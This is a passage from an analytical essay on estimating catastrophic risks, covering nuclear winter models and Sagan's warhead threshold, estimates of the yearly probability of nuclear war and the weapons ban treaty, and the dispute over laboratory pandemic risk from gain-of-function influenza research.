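If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be 16 times too high or too low. In his main scenario, Sagan assumed that 12,000 square kilometres of inner city would burn, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and that 1.1 per cent of this fuel would become smoke, which gives about 13 million tonnes. He assumed that 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs would also burn, with less fuel per square metre but more smoke from each tonne of fuel, which gives about 124 million tonnes. About nine-tenths of the smoke from cities therefore depends on the assumptions about suburbs. For rural targets, Small and Bush found in 1985 that there was 10 to 100 times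 less fuel than earlier estimates had assumed.

### The 1983 calculation

Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed the idea of nuclear winter in 1982, according to Resources' *Thoughts on nuclear winter*. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, made the first detailed estimates, using models they had developed to study volcanic eruptions. The group's five members, including Sagan, became known by their initials as TTAPS. They examined several dozen possible wars, and Sagan presented five.

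| Scenario | Total yield (megatons) | Share of yield on cities or industry | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military targets and cities (main scenario) | 5,000 | 20% | 10,400 |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | none | 2,250 |
| Cities only | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Military targets only, severe | 5,000 | none | 700 |
| Military targets and cities, severe | 10,000 | 15% | 16,160 |

In the "severe" scenarios the group used adverse but plausible values for quantities such as the amount of dust, and in the others it used the values it thought most likely. It found that in many wars of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust would encircle the Earth within one or two weeks and reduce daylight to a few per cent of normal. In *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues later summarised the predicted cooling as 10 to 25°C on average over land and 30 to 35°C in continental interiors.

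The most surprising result was that a 100-megaton war, using less than 1 per cent of the world's strategic megatonnage, still caused severe cooling because every bomb fell on a city. Part of this result came from the group's assumption that 3.3 per cent of the burned material became smoke, three times the share it assumed for inner cities in its main scenario.

The model was also one-dimensional, so it calculated how particles moved up and down but not how winds spread them. It treated land and ocean separately, so the sea could not warm the land. Sagan estimated that air circulation would reduce a drop of 40°C to about 30°C, but he ignored this correction "to provide a small margin of safety". That is sensible when the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, but it means he knowingly presented a larger drop than his best estimate. He also left out some effects that would have made matters worse,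 such as soot lasting longer in dry air at high altitude.

### Sagan's threshold

The group announced its findings at a conference in Washington on 31 October 1983. According to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, some 600 people attended, and Soviet scientists said by satellite that they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. Reason's sceptical *Nuclear Winter* (1985) noted that the first article in a scientific journal appeared only on 23 December.

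In his own article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan went on to discuss policy. He estimated that more smoke would make little difference up to about 100 million tonnes, beyond which the effects would rapidly become severe. He equated that threshold with "very roughly" 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads.

If Sagan was right, a surprise attack would be suicidal. Destroying the other side's missiles, bomber bases and command posts would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, enough to cause a nuclear winter that would reach the attacker even if nobody fired back. Sagan thought that leaders who understood this would be less likely to attack, but he didn't want to rely on every future leader being rational and every computer working. If the world's arsenals were well below the threshold, he argued, no combination of irrational leaders and computer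 failures could cause a nuclear winter. About a thousand warheads would still deter an attack, since governments had considered arsenals of that size sufficient in the 1950s and 1960s.

He also argued that the possibility of extinction greatly increased the stakes. If humanity could otherwise survive for another ten million years with a population of about 5 billion and lifetimes of 100 years, extinction would prevent 500 trillion lives. That is about a million times the several hundred million deaths people had expected from a nuclear war.

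Sagan wanted negotiators to derive the treaty limit directly from the danger point, so his proposal depended on a number he could not support very well. The amount of smoke a warhead produces depends on what it hits, and in the same article he put the threshold at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large ones at missile silos. Even for cities, the number is very sensitive to his assumptions. With the smoke share from the 100-megaton scenario, about 30,000 square kilometres of inner city must burn to produce 100 million tonnes of smoke. That would take 1,000 warheads if each burned 30 square kilometres. With the smoke share from the main scenario, it would take 3,000, which is outside his range.

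*Resources* reported that researchers agreed some version of nuclear winter would follow a nuclear attack but differed about thresholds. Sagan acknowledged the uncertainty and said prudent governments should assume a threshold below 500. His critics thought the uncertainty should have made him more cautious about the claim. Seitz (1986) pronounced the theory dead in a newspaper article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, which began with Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence. Brian Martin's *Nuclear Winter* is fairer to both camps. He observed that each claimed to speak for science, while some of the theory's proponents were also campaigning for the policies they thought it implied.

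### A milder winter and the Pentagon's reply

The first official reviews largely supported TTAPS. According to a volume from the National Academies, the US National Research Council called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and thought the effects were about equally likely to be worse or milder than in the main scenario. In 1985 the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) made a much stronger statement in a study by hundreds of scientists from some twenty or more countries. SCOPE expected fires "of a size unprecedented in history" and focused its report mainly on their smoke.

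*Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) argued that the cooling would be considerably milder. Three-dimensional models accounted for winds carrying heat from the oceans to the land and rain removing some of the smoke. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". The new results made extinction much less plausible, but cooling of a few degrees could still ruin harvests in countries that stayed out of the war. The results also weakened the argument for a particular limit on warheads. If the harm grows steadily with the amount of smoke, every cut in arsenals makes a war somewhat less destructive, but there is no number of warheads below which the world is safe.

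The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the research in 1986. Its report, *Nuclear Winter*, called the theory plausible but found major uncertainties about how a war would be fought, how much smoke the fires would produce and how well computers could model the climate.

The Pentagon accepted that there might be a danger but replied that the answer was to keep deterring nuclear war. Sagan had raised the estimated loss from such a war, which made it more important to keep its probability low. People who thought that large arsenals prevented war could therefore use his findings to argue for keeping them, and he had no probability estimate with which to refute them. His best reply was that even a very small chance of deterrence failing was unacceptable if the result could end civilisation. He also rejected the idea that missile defences would solve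 the problem, because optimists expected 5 to 30 per cent of attacking missiles to get through, and 5 per cent of 10,000 warheads is 500, the bottom of his range.

Some strategists proposed smaller, more accurate weapons that would start fewer fires. Sagan had expected this and warned that such weapons would be ideal for a surprise attack, because they could disarm an enemy without harming the attacker's climate. The Pentagon did not adopt the idea. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* notes that the Pentagon kept seeking large warheads and that its plans still called for attacking cities. In 1985 it received a contractor's study of what nuclear winter might mean for national security. The Los Angeles Times obtained the study, which did not represent official policy, and reported on it in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

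### Reagan, Gorbachev and the treaties of 1987 and 1991

Scientists who work on nuclear winter have since claimed that it helped to end the arms race. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, which some of them wrote for Physics Today, states that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev recognised the potential environmental damage and devised treaties to reduce their arsenals. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, asserts that there is "strong evidence" that nuclear winter significantly influenced the two leaders' meetings in 1985 and 1986, but cites none.

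Records from the 1980s show that American officials took nuclear winter seriously. In 1983 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory reported that a nuclear exchange could "dramatically affect the atmosphere's temperature", according to the National Security Archive. A Pentagon agency referred to "atmospheric trauma" in a February 1984 briefing, and a 1988 government study projected severe disruption of food supplies. Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible" (National Security Archive (2022)). This evidence does not show that the idea changed which arms agreements he was willing to sign.

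American intelligence knew even less about what Soviet leaders believed. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a CIA assessment from December 1984, concluded that the United States understood Soviet research relatively well and knew what Soviet leaders said in public, but that their private views "are not known". Soviet leaders had a reason to publicise the theory whether or not they believed it, because it supported their criticism of American weapons plans. The assessment cannot show what Gorbachev thought, since he took power only in March 1985.

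The treaties show little sign of Sagan's reasoning. The 1987 treaty abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, a category with no special connection to smoke. The 1991 treaty allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, or 12,000 in total, which was six times the top of Sagan's range. Concern about nuclear winter may have strengthened the two leaders' wish for cuts, but it does not seem to have determined the size of those cuts.

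Later reductions came closer to what he wanted. The 2002 treaty called for 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads per side, or 3,400 to 4,400 in total, about twice the top of his range. By then few people were discussing the threshold. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) attributes the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics.

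### Smaller wars and larger famines

In 2007 Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues revived the subject with a study of a war between India and Pakistan. They concluded that it could take far fewer warheads to cause a nuclear winter than scientists had thought.

Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated the resulting famine in 2022. As Ingram summarises their results, even a limited war could starve more than a billion people, most of them in countries that were not fighting. A war in which the United States and Russia used all their deployed warheads could starve 5 billion within three years. The three wars that Ingram took from this study would use about 0.1, 1.6 and 28 per cent of the two countries' combined explosive power, or roughly 1.5, 25 and 440 megatons by his estimate of their arsenals. The smallest is far below the 100 megatons that seemed surprising in 1983. To estimate deaths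 from the amount of soot, the modellers also have to make assumptions about trade, food stocks and what farmers would plant in colder weather.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires in more detail and concluded that too little soot would reach the stratosphere for an India–Pakistan war to cause a global winter. They and Robock's group then argued in print about the assumptions. Ingram thinks later observations strongly support Robock's side. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose as high as 23 kilometres as the sun heated it, and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. This is good evidence that sunlight lifts soot, but it does not show how much soot a burning city would produce, which is also in dispute.

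In 2021 the US Congress asked the National Academies to assess the evidence but to leave out radioactive fallout. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identified major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and recommended that government agencies support systematic comparisons of the competing models. At its launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee said researchers should concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reported that scientists remained divided. Nearly forty years after the General Accounting Office's review, some of the same questions about war plans, smoke and climate models are still open.

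### Does knowing about it change opinions?

Sagan assumed that people who understood nuclear winter would be less willing to use nuclear weapons. Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge, tested this in January 2023 in an online survey of 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of each group looked for a minute at two graphics about nuclear winter based on the 2022 famine study. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded three bombs of about 15 kilotons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants then said how their government should respond.

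| Support for a nuclear strike on Russia | Did not see the graphics | Saw the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |

Support was therefore about three percentage points lower among people who had seen the graphics. Ingram reported this as a relative fall of 13 per cent in Britain and 16 per cent in the United States, and called his results statistically significant. By a standard test, the difference is significant at the 95 per cent level when the two countries are combined, but not in either country alone.

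He found larger effects among supporters of the governing parties. Among American Democrats, 24.6 per cent of those who had not seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike, compared with 15.8 per cent of those who had. For British Conservatives the figures were 33.3 and 22.3 per cent, but these represent only 38 and 27 people. The American result is also odd, because the information apparently had no effect on anyone except Democrats. The group that saw the graphics had 30 fewer supporters of a strike among Democrats but only 27 fewer overall, so it had three more among other Americans.

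One of the graphics also included deaths from the explosions, so the survey can't show how much of the difference was due to nuclear winter. ScienceAlert (2023) noted that the report had not been peer reviewed. An earlier American experiment by Koch and Wells (2021), summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, found that vivid information about the consequences of a nuclear attack reduced support for using nuclear weapons. The two studies suggest that consequence estimates can influence public opinion, at least briefly. They do not show what a president would do in a crisis, and Koch and Wells found that people were more willing to support an attack if the president had made the decision.

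Few respondents knew much about nuclear winter to begin with. Only 1.6 per cent of the British and 5.2 per cent of the Americans said they understood it well from recent academic studies. More remembered the debate of the 1980s.

### The United Nations panel

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution, backed by a coalition of 48 countries, according to *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security). UNA-UK reports that 144 countries voted in favour, including China and eight members of NATO. Britain, France and Russia voted against.

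The panel's mandate is wider than that of the National Academies. It covers radiation as well as climate, and the effects on health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy over periods from days to decades (UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The United Nations says its last study of this kind appeared in 1988. The mandate does not include the likelihood of war, so the panel will produce another estimate of consequences.

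The Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto Kramis chairs the UN panel on nuclear war, whose 21 members include specialists in radiation, climate, medicine and agriculture. They work in seven groups, review existing research and meet every three months, according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. At the launch one member, Tomonaga, told reporters that the panel hoped to show "through the power of science" that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. Announcing this conclusion before the work had begun may make it harder to persuade the governments that voted against the panel. His claim is also stronger than that of the 2022 famine study, which found that a full-scale war would threaten the survival of the remaining 3 billion people but did not predict that they would all die.

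The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York on 30 April 2026, during a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026). UNODA's *Session Program* lists another session in Geneva from 14 to 18 September 2026. The panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027.

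## The probability of nuclear war and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons

Sagan could estimate what a nuclear war would do to the climate, but not its probability. Politicians, engineers and forecasters have tried to estimate that probability since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and their answers range from a few hundredths of a per cent a year to several per cent. Although nobody had settled which answer was right, most of the world's governments voted in 2017 for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

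### The odds in October 1962

President Kennedy gave the best-known estimate. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, quoted him as putting the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman compares this with what Kennedy's advisers remembered. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury Secretary, said they had not thought there was "any real risk" of one. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, remembered thinking that he might not live out the week.

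Kennedy's figure is second-hand and refers to war, not necessarily nuclear war. It was a judgement, as Bundy's was, and both men lacked important facts. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an invasion of Cuba, but neither man knew that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel one. They also did not know that the Soviet submarines American destroyers were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes. According to a member of one crew, his captain ordered the torpedo armed before another officer calmed him down. These discoveries make Dillon's confidence look misplaced, but they don't show that Kennedy's number was right.

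### Hellman's 1 per cent a year

In 2008 Hellman estimated the yearly chance that another crisis over Cuba would end in full-scale nuclear war. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, describes the four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. With his numbers, the calculation is

0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) ≈ 0.0002 to 0.005

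or 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. The first two numbers come from history and amount to one crisis in fifty years. The last two are judgements, since no crisis has gone that far. Hellman called the result a lower bound because it left out every other route to war. He compared it with the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power stations.

He later used a simpler argument to put the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1 per cent, by which he means anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. He considers 10 per cent probably too high, because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. A チance of 0.1 per cent is probably too low, because it implies that present policies could continue for about a thousand years. At one major crisis every 66 years, that would mean about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear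 war.

The upper limit of 10 per cent a year is sound, because at that rate the chance of 66 years without a nuclear war is about one in a thousand. The lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly chance of war of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. Bundy's odds imply 0.015 per cent, well below the figure that Hellman rejects as too low. Someone who trusts Bundy over Kennedy therefore has little reason to accept an estimate of 1 per cent a year.

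### What eighty years without a nuclear war can show

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of one within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. A child with a life expectancy of 85 years would have a 57 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime. The chance of eighty years without nuclear war is about 45 per cent (0.99⁸⁰) if the yearly chance is 1 per cent, and 92 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower estimate by only about two to one, which is weak evidence on such an important question.

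This arithmetic assumes the same chance every year, but the real chance varies. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the risk in those 66 years. He uses a constant rate only because nobody can predict when the next such month will come. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1 per cent a year to 17 per cent.

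The long-run chance of nuclear war depends mainly on the sum of the yearly chances, so variation from year to year does not by itself invalidate the calculation. Ignorance of the average rate is a bigger problem. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that deterrence never fails and a 10 per cent chance that it fails at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The chance of war next year is then 1 per cent. The chance over 50 years is about 10 per cent, rather than the 40 per cent that a constant 1 per cent a year would give, because war can happen only if deterrence is fallible. Governments can also learn from a crisis, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline after 1962. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* states that even a very low yearly likelihood makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, but only if that likelihood does not decrease.

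The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks that the known near misses, though a biased sample, can help set a lower bound on the risk of nuclear war but cannot give a precise estimate. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* notes that declassified papers and testimony have revealed many moments when the Cuban crisis might have escalated, but treats it as debatable whether these moments show how likely deterrence is to fail.

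Estimating a probability from an incident is harder still. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests a roughly 50 per cent chance that the British general would have shared the American's view, since one of the two officers thought the risk worth taking, but two officers are too few to support any percentage.

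### A fault tree for false alarms

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler asked how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. They built a fault tree around the American warning system, which handles an alarm in stages. A signal from one kind of sensor starts an investigation. If another kind of sensor confirms the signal, commanders assess the threat, and if they are confident that it is real, they brief the President. He may then have only minutes to decide whether to launch before incoming missiles could prevent an organised reply.

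From 1977 to 1983, the American warning system recorded between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year. In three of those seven years, two alarms reached the second stage, and in the other four none did. No false alarm is known to have reached an American president for a decision. In 1995, however, Russian warning systems misidentified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached the country's leaders, who did not fire.

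Barrett and colleagues used a standard statistical rule to estimate the chance that a leader would launch. The rule starts by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases on record. With one alarm and no launch, the average probability is one in three. That figure mostly reflects the lack of cases, and they acknowledge that their method's weaknesses may be most obvious here. Under the same rule, halving the assumed number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because fewer past alarms also mean less evidence that officers catch them.

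The model was run 10,000 times, with each uncertain input drawn from a range. The average yearly chance of a mistaken launch was 2 per cent, the median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. About half the average risk came from crises between the two countries, although they were assumed to be in crisis less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The median falls to 0.3 per cent if leaders are assumed never to believe an alarm outside a crisis.

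The more useful results concern ways to reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If both lowered the alert level of their forces half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the risk would fall by about half. These relative reductions are probably more reliable than the yearly figures, because many of the same errors affect the estimates with and without each measure.

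### What specialists expect

A 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists how likely a nuclear attack was. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports median answers of 10 per cent within five years and 20 per cent within ten. But 79 per cent of the respondents expected any attack to come from terrorists, so these are not really estimates of nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues think the survey's design probably pushed the answers upwards. No attack had happened by 2015, but that does not refute the 20 per cent forecast, which left an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

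Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, ran a much more thorough survey in 2024. They recruited 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The participants spent a median of nine hours on the questions and explained their answers in writing. The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median specialist put the chance at 5 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. A separate sample of 401 members of the public put it at 10 per cent.

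| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | about 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch by mistake | 0.9% (median) |
| Lugar survey | Nuclear attack, probably by terrorists | about 2% |
| 2024 specialists | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| 2024 superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly, but not only, because they cover different events. The 2024 survey also included a question about "inadvertent" detonations, using the definition from Barrett and colleagues. The median specialist gave a 1.3 per cent chance of one anywhere in the world before 2030, or about 0.2 per cent a year. That is roughly a quarter of the fault tree's median for the United States and Russia alone. The superforecasters' figure was about 0.02 per cent a year, at the bottom of the fault tree's range.

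There is no good way to tell which group is right. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months. They also disagree widely about nuclear risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), eight forecasters with excellent records estimated in March 2022 the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month, and their answers ran from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. The middle half of the 2024 specialists' answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Few of the specialists came from Russia, China or the Koreas.

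Williams and colleagues also asked how much each of six policies would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and how likely governments were to adopt it.

| Policy | Reduction, specialists | Reduction, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Reviews of safeguards against accidental use | 20% | 10% | 15% |
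| Limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the comprehensive test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| American president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Ban on producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked |

If the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is 5 per cent, halving it would save at least 250,000 expected lives, because the survey defines a catastrophe as causing more than 10 million deaths. The figure could be far higher, since a large war might kill billions through famine. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to calculate whether a policy is worth its cost. The survey also included no question about how abolishing nuclear weapons would affect the risk.

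### From near misses to a ban

Governments and campaigners who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons made their case without waiting for better estimates of the probability of nuclear war. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, which turned attention from the balance between arsenals to what a detonation would do to people. Chatham House, a research institute in London, published a study of near misses in 2014. Together, the conferences and the study supported the argument that a detonation would do intolerable harm and that the chance of one was clearly above zero.

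A UN General Assembly conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017, and it took effect on 22 January 2021 (VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*). It bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Because the treaty allows no nuclear weapons at all, negotiators did not need to know whether the yearly chance of nuclear war was 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has argued that total elimination is "the only guarantee" against their use (allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026)).

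Taken literally, the claim that no chance above zero is tolerable would rule out almost everything, as the pencil example showed. The campaign could better argue that the risk recurs every year that the weapons exist, and that the near misses show how a war could plausibly start. But the campaign still has to show that a world without nuclear weapons would be safer, which the nuclear states deny.

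### The same record, read as success

On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared it incompatible with deterrence and said they would never join. They credit nuclear weapons with preventing war between the great powers since 1945. Participants in the 2024 survey who gave low forecasts reasoned similarly, citing the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 and the fear of mutual destruction. James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, expected reliance on deterrence to last "more or less in perpetuity", but McNamara, another former defence secretary, thought that combining fallible people with nuclear weapons indefinitely "will destroy nations".

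This disagreement is about whether nuclear weapons raise or lower the chance of war, so a larger estimate of the harm cannot settle it, as the Pentagon's reply to Sagan showed. Disarmament might raise the chance of war if, for example, rivals raced to rebuild their arsenals in a crisis.

Conventional war matters too. Suppose a war between great powers would kill 80 million people with conventional weapons, about as many as the Second World War, and 800 million with nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons then save lives on balance only if they make such a war more than ten times less likely. There were two world wars between 1900 and 1945. At that rate, the chance of eighty years without a third would be only about 3 per cent, so something probably changed. The record does not show that the rate fell tenfold, or that nuclear weapons were the cause. (Starting the count in 1900 also flatters deterrence,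 because Europe had gone most of the previous century without a general war.)

Deterrence also gives its supporters a reason not to reduce the risk too far. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that deterrence works only because there is some danger of nuclear war, and asks whether we are sure we want to reduce that danger. A 1995 US Strategic Command report, which Hellman quotes, advised that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed". A government that follows this advice deliberately makes its rivals more afraid, which may discourage an attack but also makes them more likely to believe a false alarm.

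### The treaty without the nuclear states

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The president of the UN General Assembly said that no binding limits applied to the two countries' strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972. He said that more than 12,000 warheads remained in the world and that he expected the total to grow (UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026)). In 2024, Williams and colleagues asked 25 specialists about a successor treaty. The specialists' median estimate was that it would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and they put the chance of getting one at 20 per cent.

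The parties to the prohibition treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, and 46 other countries sent observers. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended (WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*). The countries that joined committed not to acquire nuclear weapons, but they had none to give up, so their membership provides little evidence about whether an estimate of risk can persuade a government to disarm.

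The conference agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. It called ending reliance on nuclear weapons "imperative". It also asked the nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control as they adopt AI. This request resembles one of the policies in the 2024 survey, and a government could accept it without giving up deterrence.

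## Laboratory pandemics and restraint in pathogen research

Virologists sometimes alter a virus to make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to learn how a natural strain might start a pandemic. This work is usually called gain-of-function research. Its critics fear that an altered virus could infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic. In the winter of 2014–15, the journal *mBio* published two estimates of that probability, which differed by a factor of about 40 million. The US government has since banned federal funding for the riskiest experiments, but governments have not agreed on any international limit.

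### From an infected worker to a pandemic

The dispute began with H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but has killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that he had made a version able to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka did similar work in the United States.

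An estimate of the danger multiplies several terms:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads widely × share of people infected × share of those who die × world population

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) uses accident records to estimate how often laboratory workers become infected. American laboratories at the second-highest level of containment had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled epidemic. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this research.

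Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. The death rate of a new strain is the least certain term, and the two researchers used a range of 1 to 60 per cent. They estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and put expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year. The 2 million seems to be a slip, since their inputs give about 17 million, and only the larger number produces an expected toll of about 2,000. The risk was higher when calculated from a government institute's records of hours worked, at 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

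Lipsitch and Inglesby called this an illustration and invited others to correct it. They conceded that extra precautions might make the true risk lower, and that a virus adapted to ferrets might not spread among people. But they warned that the risk could be higher in countries with looser standards.

### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier replied six weeks later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident records but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory.

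| Step | Reason for reducing the risk | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | None of the recorded infections involved a virus | 4 |
| Infection | Ten people have access, against an average of about 34 | 3.4 |
| Infection | Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Infection | Vaccination of staff | 2.9 |
| Infection | Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Spread | Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
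| Spread | Quarantine | 100 |
| Spread | The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |

The reductions for infection multiply to about 2,000, which lowers the expected rate to less than one infection in a million years. The reductions for spread multiply to 20,000, so the chance of spread accounts for more of the gap than the chance of infection does. With both sets of reductions, Fouchier expected an infection that spread beyond the worker "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". He also thought Lipsitch and Inglesby's death toll was unrealistic, but he offered no figure of his own, so the gap does not reflect that disagreement.

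Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every line of the calculation. If no viral infection occurred in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, close to their original figure. They called the factor of 10 for better facilities arbitrary. Many of the workers in the accident records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the risk again for these measures counted the same protection twice. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100.

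Their best objection was that Fouchier's precautions could all fail together. He had multiplied his factors as if they were independent, a mistake that can also spoil a fault tree. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, even the strictest quarantine cannot reduce the risk of spread by more than a factor of ten. The precautions also do nothing for people outside the laboratory, and in three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe.

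Fouchier was right that the risk at an average laboratory is a poor guide to the risk at a very careful one, and his critics agreed that extra precautions should lower the estimate somewhat. But his final number is too small to believe. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and that the risk in that case is the lowest in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The chance of a pandemic is then about one in a million per laboratory-year, or roughly 30,000 times his highest figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby made the same point, citing Ord and colleagues.

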